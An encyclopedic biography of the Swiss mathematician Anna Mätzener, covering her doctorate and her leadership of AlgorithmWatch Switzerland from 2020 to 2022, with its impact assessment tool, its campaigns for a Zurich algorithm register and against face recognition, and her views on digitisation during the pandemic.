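# Anna Mätzener: career and leadership of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland

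## Education and work before September 2020

Anna Mätzener is a Swiss mathematician who was the first managing director of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland from September 2020 to October 2022. The non-profit association, also called AlgorithmWatch CH, studies and campaigns on software that makes or prepares decisions about people. Before opening its Zurich office, she completed a doctorate in mathematics and worked in scientific publishing and at a school. AlgorithmWatch CH's farewell notice, *A heartfelt thank you! Anna Mätzener is leaving us* (2022), called her "instrumental" in the association's development. Its *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023) reports that the business magazine BILANZ and its partners included her in their list of 100 "Digital Shapers" in both 2021 and 2022.

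### ADM systems and algorithmic accountability

An algorithm is a set of instructions, much like a recipe. Angela Müller, Mätzener's successor in Zurich, gave the example of adding spaghetti when the water boils in *Es geht nicht darum, Technologie zu verteufeln* (Knobel, 2024). An automated decision-making (ADM) system applies such instructions to a decision. *Algorithmen am Arbeitsplatz* (Dürr, 2024), a guide for trade unions, uses the term for systems that partly or fully automate a decision process. This covers both a program that only ranks job applications for a recruiter and one that sends out rejections by itself. *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (AlgorithmWatch CH, 2023) gives other examples, including software that processes tax returns, diagnoses illnesses, predicts crimes, or forecasts how well a refugee will do on the labour market.

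In *Alle Menschen müssen wissen, welche digitalen Möglichkeiten es gibt*, an essay for a forum on democracy after the pandemic, Mätzener (2021) wrote that these systems collect data, evaluate it statistically, and then decide on the basis of values that people have set. For example, a bank's software might estimate from past loans that an applicant has a one in ten chance of defaulting. People at the bank would have decided beforehand whether that risk was too great, and a different bank could decide differently. This is why she called an ADM system "socio-technical", and why the term covers the rules and institutions around the software as well as the code. AlgorithmWatch CH also has a more combative reason for avoiding "artificial intelligence" where it can: the term has no clear definition, and companies and governments both use it for their own ends.

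Algorithmic accountability is the demand that those who use ADM systems disclose them, justify them and answer for any harm the systems cause. AlgorithmWatch CH gives the example of an Instagram user who loses their account after posting a picture and receives an explanation that doesn't tell them why. With disclosure, the user would learn whether software had made the decision and on what grounds. Justification would require the company to defend the rule, which may be a bad one. Since neither would restore the account, the user also needs somewhere to complain and someone with the power to put the matter right. Mätzener stressed this last part, writing that where technology leads to discrimination against particular groups, there must be effective and accessible ways to hold people and institutions responsible.

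Campaigners usually ask for transparency first, but the word is awkward in this field. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig began *„Transparente“ Algorithmen in Staat und Privatwirtschaft?* (2016), a talk on algorithms in government and business, by warning that programmers tend to call a procedure "transparent" when the user does not notice it at all. The accountability movement wants nearly the opposite.

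### AlgorithmWatch in Berlin

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that researches and campaigns on the social effects of automated decision-making (ADM) systems. According to the European AI Fund's undated *Interview with Matthias Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch*, it analyses how automated decisions affect human behaviour, points out ethical conflicts, and explains the systems to the general public. It also builds coalitions with people from other disciplines to work out better uses for the systems. The Fund calls AlgorithmWatch the leading organisation in its field, but readers may want to discount this judgement a little because it introduces a friendly interview.

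Anna Lena Schiller, a designer and project manager who joined the Berlin staff in 2020, worked on unding.de, a website where people could report cases of "algorithms gone rogue", as she puts it in *Anna Lena Schiller*, her speaker profile for the Berlin digital conference re:publica. Such reports give a watchdog accounts from the people affected, which published documentation rarely provides.

At the end of 2019, AlgorithmWatch began planning a sister organisation in Switzerland with money from the Migros Pioneer Fund, the funding programme of a large Swiss retail group. Mätzener would later run it, though none of her earlier jobs, as her biographies describe them, involved automated decision-making systems.

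### A doctorate in mathematics

According to her AlgorithmWatch CH staff profile, *Dr. Anna Mätzener*, Mätzener holds a doctorate in mathematics from the University of Zurich, where she minored in philosophy and Italian linguistics. The profile also lists German, English, French and Italian as her languages.

The profile gives no thesis title, but she is very probably the *Ramagul Gulasan Anna Mätzener* listed in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, an online register of mathematical doctorates. The entry records a 2011 doctorate from Zurich with the thesis *Measuring geodesics' aperiodicity*, supervised by the geometer Viktor Schroeder. The match is an inference from the name (a longer form than the one she uses professionally), the subject and the university. Neither the register nor AlgorithmWatch makes the connection explicitly.

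A geodesic is the closest thing to a straight line on a curved surface. Radeschi (2017), in *Closed geodesics on surfaces and Riemannian manifolds*, describes geodesics as paths that take the shortest route between nearby points, and calls them closed if they return to where they started. On a perfect sphere, every geodesic is closed, so someone who walks straight ahead along the equator or any other great circle will eventually return to the start and repeat the same path. On other surfaces, a straight path can be aperiodic, meaning that it winds around endlessly without ever closing.

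Some paths that never repeat exactly come closer to repeating than others. One may follow its earlier course closely for a long way before drifting off, while another may hardly ever do this. The second is in some sense more aperiodic, but a yes-or-no definition of aperiodicity doesn't capture the difference. The problem is to find a number that does.

The year after the thesis, Schroeder returned to the problem with his Zurich colleague Steffen Weil in *Aperiodic Sequences and Aperiodic Geodesics* (2012). The paper does not cite Mätzener, so it helps explain the question but is not evidence of what she proved. Schroeder and Weil start with a simpler object than a path, an endless string of symbols from a finite alphabet. The recurrence time for blocks of a given length is the smallest number of places between the starts of two identical blocks of that length. In the periodic string 011011011...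 it never exceeds three, however long the blocks are. If the recurrence time grows without limit as the blocks get longer, the string is aperiodic, and the speed of the growth shows how aperiodic it is.

Two symbols can form only 256 different blocks of eight, so among any 257 successive starting places at least two must have the same block, and the recurrence time cannot be more than 256. In general, for an alphabet of $k$ symbols and blocks of length $m$, the recurrence time cannot be more than $k^m$.

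Familiar examples fall far short of this. The Morse-Thue sequence, which begins 0110100110010110, is a classic aperiodic string built by repeatedly appending a copy of the string so far with the zeros and ones swapped. No block in it recurs sooner than its own length, but some blocks of eight recur after exactly eight places, while the upper limit is 256. A string produced by coin tosses does even worse, because it will almost certainly contain a run of nine zeros somewhere, and inside that run a block of eight zeros recurs after a single place. Schroeder and Weil show that a randomly chosen string has probability zero of avoiding early repetition everywhere.

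They also show that such strings exist and can come arbitrarily close to the upper limit. For any $\delta$ below 1, there is a string whose recurrence time is at least $k^{\delta m}$ once the blocks are long enough. The proof uses a counting argument. It builds the string one symbol at a time and rules out every continuation that would repeat a block too early. Enough candidates remain at each step for their number to keep growing by a fixed factor, so the construction can always continue.

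A similar idea works for geodesics. A stretch of path of length $l$ replaces the block, and two stretches count as the same if they stay within a fixed small distance of each other throughout. One must also ignore the first few instants, because any path is close to where it was a moment ago. Schroeder and Weil study closed hyperbolic manifolds, which are spaces of finite size, without an edge, that curve like a saddle at every point. In $n$ dimensions, the recurrence time can grow no faster than about $e^{(n-1)l}$, which is $e^l$ for a surface, and again some geodesics come arbitrarily close to this limit. Their theorem requires the injectivity radius (roughly the distance one can go from any point before the space wraps round and meets itself) to exceed $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39, though they believe the result holds without this condition.

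### Publishing and teaching

After her studies, Mätzener worked as an editor for mathematics and the history of science at an international scientific publisher. She then taught mathematics at a high school in Zurich, which was her work "most recently" before the new post, according to AlgorithmWatch CH's staff profile. The dates of both jobs are missing. If the 2011 thesis is hers, the two jobs probably fill much of the nine years up to September 2020, but it is unclear how she divided that time between them or whether there was a gap.

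The profile also does not name the publisher or the school that employed Mätzener. Neither does AlgorithmWatch CH's *Let’s celebrate*, an article for the first anniversary of the Zurich office, nor the biographical note to her 2021 essay. The note does add that the school was a Gymnasium, the type of secondary school that prepares pupils for university. Unlike the other two texts, it introduces the publisher and the school with "u. a.", German for "among other things", so she may have had other jobs that the short biographies leave out. The three texts are similar enough to suggest a common origin, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

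An editor at a scientific publisher typically looks for authors, has specialists assess their proposals, and sees the accepted books through to print. Combining mathematics with history of science is an established practice. Birkhäuser, a Swiss mathematics publisher, has had at least two editors with both fields in their job title. One of them says on her staff page, *Dr. Frida Trotter*, that she is responsible for much of the history of science list and a few series in pure mathematics, and that her academic background helps her in the work. The other page, *Sarah Goob*, lists series ranging from the collected works of Leonhard Euler, the eighteenth-century mathematician from Basel, to monographs for present-day specialists such as *Progress in Mathematics*. An editor with a list like that works with historians who edit old letters and Latin treatises, and also with mathematicians whose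 books perhaps a few hundred people can read. Neither page mentions Mätzener, so they illustrate the occupation but don't show where she worked.

### The move to AlgorithmWatch

The biographies do not explain why Mätzener, a mathematics teacher, took charge of a new campaigning organisation. AlgorithmWatch CH's profile lists her work at the publisher and then at the school, but gives no reason for her next step. According to AlgorithmWatch CH's anniversary article, the Berlin organisation wanted a Swiss office because its founders thought the power of algorithms belonged on the political agenda in Switzerland. The article does not cover how they found Mätzener or what drew her to the job.

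Mätzener studied mathematics, with philosophy on the side, and worked as a teacher. In hindsight, her studies seem a natural fit for work on the ethics of algorithms, and teaching gave her practice in explaining technical subjects. But many people with the same training never work in the field, and AlgorithmWatch does not claim that her studies or her teaching led her to it.

If Mätzener has publicly described her education and earlier work, she most likely did so in one of three appearances from early 2022, which AlgorithmWatch CH lists in its annual report. On 28 January, sixteen months into the post, she spoke about the theme "Free" at an online event of the talk series CreativeMornings for audiences in Zurich, Basel and Fribourg. On 15 February GEWA published an interview with her by Esther Wyler about transparency in artificial intelligence. On 5 April the *Sonntagsblatt* published a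 piece about her and how AlgorithmWatch was advancing digital ethics.

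## Leading AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, 2020 to 2022

### The founding and the first months

When Mätzener started work in September 2020, AlgorithmWatch Switzerland had existed for about two months. AlgorithmWatch CH's annual report for 2022 dates the founding to 29 June 2020 and lists three founding members, Sarah Genner, Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp. Matzat and Spielkamp had also co-founded AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, and Spielkamp, who ran the Berlin organisation, was president of the Swiss one. According to the same report, Mätzener took over the leadership after the founding. She was therefore the first managing director but not a founder, although she opened the office and seems to have been its only employee for the first six months.

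In 2022 the three founding members still made up the whole board and were the association's only members. Berlin had two of the three seats. Mätzener ran the Zurich office, which handled the daily business and set the strategy together with the board.

One reason AlgorithmWatch gave in its launch notice for opening a Swiss office was that Switzerland is a federal state, so ADM systems in different parts of the country come under different legal frameworks. This helps explain why the office aimed so much of its work in the next two years at cantons and cities.

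The office was on Spindelstrasse in Zurich. The pandemic complicated its start, but AlgorithmWatch CH lists results from the first months including a German newsletter, stories in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) and on Swiss public radio, and a study of the legal and ethical questions AI raises.

### Staff and money

Angela Müller joined in March 2021 as senior policy manager. She had studied law and political philosophy and had written her dissertation on human rights. Tobias Urech followed in June as campaigner and fundraiser, after working on the campaign for a wider anti-discrimination law in a national referendum. Mätzener, a mathematician, now led an office with one person for policy and one for campaigns.

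The team grew from three to five during 2022. Fabienne Leuenberger joined as operations manager in September. Bettina Dürr and Estelle Pannatier, who both work on policy, joined in November, after Mätzener had left. In May 2022, the Swiss and Berlin teams met in Brandenburg for three days, their first retreat since the pandemic, and adopted a mission statement and an internal code of conduct.

The accounts in the 2022 annual report show an organisation that was growing quickly and had almost no reserves.

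| Swiss francs | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 272,186 | 384,266 |
| Staff costs | 217,244 | 309,730 |
| Surplus for the year | 535 | 4,644 |
| Equity at year end | 580 | 5,224 |
| Short-term liabilities at year end | 521,109 | 437,192 |

Income rose by 41 per cent, and about four francs in every five went on staff in both years. The equity at the end of 2022 would have paid for roughly five days of spending at that year's rate. The liabilities were large by comparison, which may be because the organisation booked money received for future work as a liability, as grant-funded organisations often do. The published balance sheet has only a single line for liabilities, so it doesn't show whether this was the case.

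The accounts give income as one total, so the Migros Pioneer Fund's exact share is unknown, but according to the annual report, the fund made the organisation's build-up possible. Start-up money like this is risky because it pays for staff and an office before an organisation has other supporters, and the salaries still have to be paid after it runs out. At the end of 2022, AlgorithmWatch Switzerland secured a multi-year grant from the Mercator Foundation Switzerland, which followed on from the Migros money. It also received small private donations and two new grants for projects on algorithms in the workplace.

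Mätzener left before the Mercator grant was secured. She may have helped to obtain it, since the foundation had already supported a panel discussion on fair and unfair algorithms in June 2022, but no source describes the negotiations. The grant did not end the dependence on a few funders. AlgorithmWatch's *Jahresbericht 2023* lists securing and diversifying its funding as a priority for 2024.

### The impact assessment tool

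The first large project began when the canton of Zurich commissioned a study of AI in public administration. A team under the law professor Nadja Braun Binder at the University of Basel worked on it with AlgorithmWatch, and Mätzener was one of its ten authors. The study appeared in February 2021 and led to a practical procedure for officials who want to use an ADM system. *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* (Loi, Mätzener and colleagues, 2021) describes that procedure.

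The procedure starts from the position of citizens, who cannot choose a different tax office the way a customer who dislikes a bank's software can try another bank. The paper concludes that authorities should have to examine every ADM system before and during its use, and it provides two checklists for doing so.

Officials fill in the first checklist, the triage, at the start of a project. Eleven of its 19 questions concern harm, four concern justice and fairness, and four concern autonomy. Some are about the system itself, such as whether anyone would have a strong motive to hack it. Others are about the person affected, such as whether they can avoid the automated procedure, whether they can prove that a decision was wrong without going to court, and whether the harm is fully reversible. One of the better questions is whether the staff in charge lack the competence, "as opposed to the power",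 to overrule the system, since an official may be allowed to reject a computer's forecast without knowing when to do so.

The paper illustrates the distinction with a spell checker. An official may use one when writing a decision about somebody's benefits, but it has no detectable influence on the outcome. By contrast, a program that forecasts how long a jobseeker will remain unemployed relies on a statistical model of personal characteristics, and if the forecast helps determine who gets a training course, it also affects access to a public service.

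If the answers indicate that a system is harmless, the authority only has to keep them and the reasons for them. Otherwise it must write a transparency report, and the triage also shows which sections the report needs. The report sets out who is responsible for what and how people can challenge a decision. Officials have to start writing it during the project, because some of the information cannot be reconstructed afterwards. Loi and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on an invented "Swiss COMPAS", a system for assessing the risk posed by criminal offenders.

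The questions are based on seven principles. Respect for autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and beneficence (doing good) count as ends in themselves, while control, transparency and accountability are means to them. The triage leaves out beneficence because it follows EU guidelines that do not include it. The first checklist is therefore much more useful for identifying possible harm than for judging whether a system is worth having.

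The paper also argues against sorting systems into general risk classes or scoring them, because the risks depend on the individual case. This seems right, but it means more work for the authority and relies heavily on its honesty. The checklist does not specify who should answer it, and an office that already wants a particular piece of software is not an ideal judge. The paper calls the triage a heuristic, not a guarantee. Its main safeguard is a public register of the results, which lets researchers and journalists check them. Where there are good reasons not to publish the results, they are disclosed confidentially to an oversight body.

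The title page lists Michele Loi "in collaboration with" Mätzener, Müller and Spielkamp. The University of Zurich's notice of the publication (2021) and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* give the same credits. Loi, an ethicist who advised the organisation on research, was thus the main author and Mätzener a contributor. Nothing shows which parts were hers. In April 2022 she led a conference session on impact assessment in public administration. Müller and Spielkamp also gave talks on the subject that year.

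The tool has remained available since she left the post. AlgorithmWatch's web page for the tool announces a revised version from December 2025, and the organisation's *Using AI responsibly* now offers it to companies as well as authorities. It is less clear whether the tool has changed any decisions. The 2022 annual report presents making it available as an achievement but names no authority that had used it.

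### The register of algorithms in the canton of Zurich

The demand for a public register soon reached the cantonal parliament. On 17 January 2022, five members from five parties, ranging from the Social Democrats on the left to the Swiss People's Party on the right, submitted a postulate, a formal request to the government, for a register of the ADM systems used by the cantonal administration. Yuste, Mäder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparenz über den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* that the canton was already using such systems in its prisons and probation work, in unemployment services and in policing. The register was to show, among other things, each system's purpose and legal basis, how it worked, what data it used, where the data came from, and who was responsible for the system.

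AlgorithmWatch Switzerland says the politicians had taken up one of its core demands. This is partly fair, since the impact assessment paper had included the demand for a register seven months earlier, but the postulate does not mention the organisation. Its only footnote cites a position paper from the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, which Thouvenin, Christen and colleagues developed at a workshop in Balsthal in August 2021. Mätzener and Spielkamp were among its sixteen authors. The position paper is the clearest documented link between Mätzener's own work and the register, though her share in it was modest. Müller, who led the policy work in Zurich, is not on the author list.

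The parliament passed the postulate on to the government in April 2022, according to a white paper by ITSL (2024), a research centre for technology law at the University of Zurich. In its annual report for that year, AlgorithmWatch Switzerland announced that Zurich would be the first canton to keep a register of all the algorithmic decision systems in its administration. The announcement was premature, because the government's bill covers only systems that may affect people's fundamental rights, according to a document of the Kantonsrat Zürich (the cantonal parliament). However, the bill also applies to municipalities, which the postulate had left out.

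The parliament passed the law by 153 votes to 24 on 23 March 2026, and on 15 April the government authorised a consultation on the ordinance that will govern the register (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2026, *Verordnung über die Information und den Datenschutz*). A committee of the parliament of Basel-Stadt had already asked for a similar register in October 2023, in a Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt document that cites the same position paper.

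### The petition against face recognition

AlgorithmWatch Switzerland asked for disclosure and oversight of most ADM systems, but it demanded that cities ban face recognition in public spaces. The technology compares the faces of passers-by with pictures in a database, such as those of wanted criminals. To find one person, it has to scan everyone who passes. A register entry would tell people about the scanning but give them no way to avoid it. AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper*, its summary of the Balsthal paper, calls such scanning mass surveillance and judges it incompatible with fundamental rights.

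AlgorithmWatch Switzerland started the petition together with Amnesty International Switzerland and Digitale Gesellschaft, a Swiss digital rights group. More than 10,000 people signed it. In May 2022 the three organisations delivered it to the city governments of Lausanne, Zurich and the other large Swiss cities.

Mätzener's two colleagues represented the campaign in public. Urech presented it at a digital rights congress in February 2022 and gave an interview about it to the Zurich weekly *P.S.* Müller argued for a ban in the magazine *Schweizer Monat* and in *NZZ am Sonntag*, and gave a keynote on the subject at the technical university ETH Zurich. Mätzener was responsible for the office at the time and may have contributed a good deal out of public view, but the annual report attributes no particular part of the campaign to her.

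Politicians in several cities put forward their own proposals, and by September 2022 both Zurich and St. Gallen had decided on a ban. AlgorithmWatch Switzerland attributes the St. Gallen decision to its own efforts. The timing makes some influence plausible, but a campaigning organisation may overstate its own influence, and the decision also depended on the votes of local politicians. The organisation's count of eight cities or cantons by the end of 2023 includes both those that had decided on a ban and those that were still considering one. The issue has since reached the cantonal parliament, the Kantonsrat Zürich, which has on its agenda an initiative for a ban from Winterthur's city parliament, dated 23 October 2025. This does not settle whether the earlier city bans are in force in 2026.

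### A study of the Swiss debate

Between autumn 2021 and spring 2022, five master's students at the University of Zurich analysed how the Swiss media discuss algorithms, with AlgorithmWatch Switzerland as their client. Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist at the university, had proposed the analysis. *Algorithmen im schweizerischen öffentlichen Diskurs* (Attinger, Fahrni and colleagues, 2022) presents the results. Mätzener and Müller signed the foreword.

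The students searched an archive of about 500 Swiss media titles for terms such as "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "big data", and found 39,695 articles in German and 14,967 in French, published between 1980 and 2021. They sorted these by topic using a classifier, a program that learned which words are typical of business, culture or sport from articles already filed under a newspaper section, then assigned the remaining articles to the most probable section. Tone was harder to judge automatically, so they read a random sample of seven per cent themselves and noted whether each article stressed the technology's opportunities, its risks, both or neither.

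In 2021, 0.53 per cent of all German-language articles in the archive dealt with algorithmic systems, about ten times the share of a decade earlier. Business was the largest topic. Culture came second, partly because of stories about robots taking over the world, and Swiss domestic politics came only third. Facebook was the most frequently named organisation.

In the German-language sample, 74 per cent of articles were neutral in tone, 13 per cent stressed risks, 11 per cent stressed opportunities and 2 per cent did both. In the French-language sample, 17 per cent stressed opportunities and 14 per cent stressed risks. Attinger and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier study that found a mostly positive tone in Germany, but they warn that the two studies used different methods.

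The study's numbers should be read with some caution. Swiss newspapers share many articles, so one text can be counted several times. A single keyword was enough to include an article, so a report on a company takeover that mentions an algorithm in passing could be included, and it would look neutral. The study left out Italian-speaking Switzerland because the archive had too little material.

In their foreword, Mätzener and Müller welcomed the balance as a constructive basis for public debate. They also suspected that so much neutral reporting might reflect a lack of awareness, especially of the risks. The students considered a similar explanation, which may be correct, but their method cannot test it because it measures what articles emphasise, not what journalists or readers know. The finding about topics gave the organisation stronger evidence for concern. If newspapers treat algorithms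 mainly as a business story, they pay less attention to the use of algorithms in welfare offices and police stations, which was the focus of much of the Zurich office's work. The organisation presented the study with a panel discussion on 6 July 2022.

### The handover to Angela Müller

Less than two months later, on 30 August 2022, AlgorithmWatch CH announced that Mätzener would leave in the autumn to pursue "new challenges". Neither the announcement nor the annual report gives any other reason. In the announcement Mätzener called the work a pleasure and an honour and said she would remain close to AlgorithmWatch.

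The same notice named Müller as her successor. Mätzener left in October and Müller took over in November, while remaining head of policy and advocacy. Müller had joined the office six months after it opened and already spoke for it in parliament and the press, so the change looked small from the outside. Two projects also started in November. One, with the trade union syndicom, was on algorithms at work. The other, with EU funding and partners across Europe, was on discrimination by recruitment software.

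## Public arguments and advisory roles from 2021

### The Zofingen essay

A year into her job, Mätzener wrote an essay for an international forum that met in the Swiss town of Zofingen on 24 and 25 September 2021 to discuss what kind of democracy should follow the pandemic. The Swiss Democracy Foundation published the four-page text, which is the fullest known statement of her views. Mätzener thought the forum was timely. The pandemic had shown that ADM systems were everywhere, she wrote, but there was still no adequate democratic process for deciding on their use. She discussed only these systems and did not claim to cover the developments that mattered most for democracy as a whole.

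She began by explaining that she preferred "ADM system" to "artificial intelligence" because human values play a part in these systems and because the software is nothing like a person. ADM systems cannot consciously act or think, she wrote, but they also never get hungry, so basic human needs do not impair them. This advantage is real but small, because a system that learns from past decisions also learns from people's bad ones, whatever caused them.

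The point about human values also fits the technology of the pandemic, though the essay does not apply it there. As with the bank's limit for risky loans, somebody has to decide how long people must have been close to an infected person before a contact tracing app warns them. A low limit keeps many healthy people at home unnecessarily, while a high one leaves some infected people without a warning.

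Mätzener found it understandable, and appropriate to the situation, that governments used every available means against the virus, including new ones such as tracing apps and digital vaccination certificates. Countries designed these tools differently, some better than others, and she acknowledged that there was plenty of discussion about the designs and data protection. But she thought there had been no real public discussion of whether the technology was the only right solution. Without that discussion, governments had very quickly built infrastructure, much of which would not simply disappear after the pandemic. She considered this a problem wherever the technology could be used for surveillance, which she thought was true in too many cases.

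The essay names none of those cases, but it refers readers to *Tracing the Tracers*, an AlgorithmWatch project that followed the use of ADM systems against the pandemic, mainly in Europe. Contrary to the essay's prediction, the Swiss federal government switched off its tracing app, the best-known Swiss example, in April 2022. One app does not refute a prediction about many systems in many countries. Still, governments evidently can dismantle such tools, and the essay would have been stronger if it had explained which kinds tend to stay.

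### Too fast and too slow

Mätzener also criticised Switzerland for digitising too little. Test results were still going to the Federal Office of Public Health by fax, and nobody added up the figures at weekends, so the data were never complete and never all covered the same period. Every measure against the virus depended on an assessment of the current situation, and she argued that the less accurate the figures were, the more cautious and the later the decisions became. This is plausible, though she gave no example, and a government without accurate data might also act early to be safe. She thought reliable infrastructure would have prevented the problem, but added that many places also lacked people who knew how to collect and handle data.

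Mätzener criticises authorities for both delay and haste in digitising, and in her account the delay causes the haste. An authority that has no working systems when a crisis begins has to build them during the crisis. This uses up resources that it urgently needs for other things, and what it builds under such pressure may be dangerous. Both criticisms support digitising earlier, in quiet times, and with more discussion.

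The advice works better for some technologies than for others. A health office can foresee that it will have to count test results in an epidemic, and it could have replaced the fax machine years before. It is much harder to imagine a public discussion of tracing apps before 2020, when few people had thought of them. With a new tool, a government must either act before the public has discussed it or wait while people fall ill. The essay gives no rule for making that choice. An obvious one would be an expiry date, so that a government could introduce a tool quickly but would lose it unless parliament voted to keep it.

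The essay also has no criterion for telling good infrastructure from dangerous infrastructure. A fast and complete system for reporting test results could become a register of who has been ill, unless its designers keep the names out. Whether they do depends on design and data protection, which she thought people had already discussed a lot, and she may have undervalued that discussion.

### Was there a real debate?

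The claim that Switzerland had no real public discussion is hard to defend as stated. Parliament debated the tracing app in June 2020 and passed a law that made its use voluntary. On 28 November 2021, two months after the forum, the country voted on changes to the Covid-19 Act that included the Covid certificate, and about 62 per cent voted yes. The campaign before the vote gave the public a chance to debate the certificate, and people who thought it was the wrong answer could vote against it.

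In her defence, she was writing about the pandemic in general, and most countries held no such vote. Even in Switzerland, the public had its say late. Developers had already built the app when parliament passed the law, and people had been showing certificates for months by the time they voted. The vote also covered a package that included financial aid, so someone could vote yes without thinking the certificate was the best solution. It would have been right to say, more narrowly, that the Swiss decided on these tools only once they existed, when a no would have meant withdrawing them.

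AlgorithmWatch's own April 2021 analysis of digital vaccine certificates, listed in an online archive by the Brussels arts association Constant, opens with a "global debate" about how people could prove their vaccination status across borders. This may be the kind of discussion about execution that Mätzener had already acknowledged. The media study by Attinger and colleagues does little to settle the matter, because a newspaper could publish arguments about a tracing app for weeks without using any of the study's search terms.

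### Her proposals

Mätzener's first proposal was public education. She argued that as many people as possible should know what digital technology can do and what is at stake, because otherwise they cannot take part in democratic decisions about it. More practically, she said that nobody will make sure a country has good digital infrastructure unless they realise the country needs it.

The following year, her office tried this kind of education by developing four short films with a team from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. The films were for *Planet Digital*, an exhibition at the Museum für Gestaltung in Zurich from 11 February to 6 June 2022. According to AlgorithmWatch CH, they dealt with child protection, support for unemployed people, loans and job applications, and with the question of when an ADM system does a society more harm than good. A museum film can reach people who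 don't read policy papers, although visitors to an exhibition about digital life are probably more interested in the subject than most.

Mätzener wanted both officials and the public to be competent, since neither building good infrastructure nor using ADM systems for everyone's benefit is trivial. She also tentatively suggested considering how to involve residents very early when a country regulates these systems. In a Swiss referendum, voters accept or reject a law only after parliament has written it, and more than a quarter of residents cannot vote because they are not citizens. Many of them apply for jobs, benefits or residence permits, so software may well affect them. The essay does not make these points explicitly or explain how early participation would work, for example whether a panel of residents would advise the government or could stop a project.

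Mätzener proposed ways of holding people and institutions responsible for discrimination. She wanted these to be fair to those held responsible, and she wanted the authorities and companies concerned to help create them. She also wrote that people should be able to try out new technologies, which does not work if everyone always starts from horror scenarios. This tone is milder than one might expect from an organisation that would soon deliver a petition to ban face recognition in public spaces, but one can favour experiments in general and still reject a particular use.

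An authority that helps design the complaints procedure knows how its own software works and may be more willing to accept the outcome, but it has an interest in limiting and delaying complaints. The essay mentions no safeguard against this, such as the public register that went with her office's impact assessment tool.

### Articles and talks in 2022

On 18 August 2022, Mätzener published a guest article in the Geneva newspaper *Le Temps*, "La liberté numérique a besoin de nous tous" ("Digital freedom needs all of us"). AlgorithmWatch CH lists the article in its media review and published it in German and French on its website. The title is similar to her argument at Zofingen that everybody has to be able to take part, but it does not show whether her views had changed.

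The same applies to the GEWA interview and the *Sonntagsblatt* piece from earlier in 2022. The interview's title uses "artificial intelligence", the term she preferred to avoid, though editors often choose headlines.

Her talks that year included two on participation. On 1 July she gave a keynote at the Zurich University of Teacher Education's summer conference, which was about taking part in a digital society. On 22 September she ran a workshop on how democratic algorithms are with Matthias Spielkamp and Tobias Urech at the Global Forum on Modern Direct Democracy in Lucerne.

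Switzerland still had no general AI law in June 2026. In Heimann's *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»* (2026), an interview with the news site watson, Mätzener's successor, Angela Müller, blamed the delay on intensive lobbying. The federal commission against racism (EKR) points out that the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland has signed, obliges the country to set up independent oversight bodies. The government aims to produce a draft law implementing the convention by the end of 2026. In Digitale Gesellschaft's *Gemeinsam für konstruktive digitale Räume* (2026), AlgorithmWatch Switzerland and three other organisations welcomed a separate government bill on online platforms and search engines, but asked that it leave no legal gaps for AI.

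### Advisory roles

In March 2022 Mätzener joined the technology ethics board of Witty Works, a Zurich company whose writing assistant points out wording that may put off or exclude some readers, for instance in a job advertisement. The company's co-founder and chief executive, Nadia Fischer, has written about how AI applications reproduce stereotypes, in a collection by the German debate site Meinungsbarometer.info.

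A seat on a company's ethics board can be awkward for the head of a watchdog, because her name gives the company some credibility whether or not it takes her advice. AlgorithmWatch CH disclosed the appointment among its milestones for the year but did not describe the board's powers or its terms. There is no sign of what advice Mätzener gave.

Mätzener met with the federal government once in April, at an advisory session on trustworthy data spaces. Daniel Markwalder, the government's delegate for digital transformation, invited her, and Simonetta Sommaruga, a member of the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, chaired the session. The official programme, Bundeskanzlei's *Beiratstreffen «Digitale Schweiz» mit Fokus «Vertrauenswürdige Datenräume»* (2022), lists it for the late afternoon of 13 April in the banqueting hall of the Bernerhof in Bern. The other outside guests included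 two members of parliament, one Green and one Social Democrat, and academics working on digital law and information systems.

BAKOM's *Verhaltenskodex für den Betrieb von vertrauenswürdigen Datenräumen basierend auf der digitalen Selbstbestimmung* (2023), a code of conduct from the federal communications office, describes a data space as a set of technical and organisational arrangements that connects people who have data with people who want to use them, so that the same data can serve several purposes. For example, a railway, a bus company and a bicycle rental firm might share data so that one app could plan a journey using all three. This sharing depends on trust, because the firms would want to know who else can see their data, and passengers would want to know whether anyone can follow their movements.

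The Federal Council had taken note of a report on 30 March, two weeks before the meeting, which recommended that Switzerland actively promote such data spaces. The advisers therefore met after the report had set the general direction, later than the very early involvement Mätzener had asked for at Zofingen, though they may still have influenced the details. The Federal Council approved the code of conduct on 8 December 2023, and nothing connects any part of it to Mätzener.

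In September 2022 Mätzener joined the expert group of the Data Science Competence Center at the Federal Statistical Office. The centre helps federal offices analyse their data with methods such as machine learning, so it supports some of the administrative uses of algorithms that AlgorithmWatch Switzerland wanted to make public. A seat in the group could give the organisation an early view of them. Mätzener left her post in October. She had sat in the group as the organisation's representative, so Müller could take over the seat in November. The annual report does not mention a similar handover for the Witty Works board.

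### The Digital Shapers list

*BILANZ* presents the Digital Shapers each year as the most important minds behind digitalisation in Switzerland. It chooses them with the newspaper *Handelszeitung*, the French-language business magazine *PME* and digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes the country as a place for digital business. Mätzener appeared for the second time on the seventh list, in August 2022.

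A jury selects people by category. *Digital Shapers 2022* (University of Basel, 2022) reports that the jury named Nadja Braun Binder, who had led the Zurich study of AI in public administration, one of the "AI Masters". Other categories were for start-ups, cybersecurity, virtual reality, manufacturing, food, and people who bring different groups together. AlgorithmWatch CH does not give Mätzener's category.

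The organisers call the winners "relentless in their pursuit of a digital future that serves all of us" (digitalswitzerland, 2022), but their page on the list gives no measurable criteria. Being on the list is therefore good evidence that people in Swiss business and media knew Mätzener's work and thought well of it, and weaker evidence of what the work achieved. It also does not mean that the jury shared her politics. Braun Binder told the organisers that she saw no need for a comprehensive AI law and preferred to adapt existing rules and add new ones for particular sectors. She did, however, want rules to make the use of ADM systems in public administration transparent, which was also one of the main demands of Mätzener's office.

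### After October 2022

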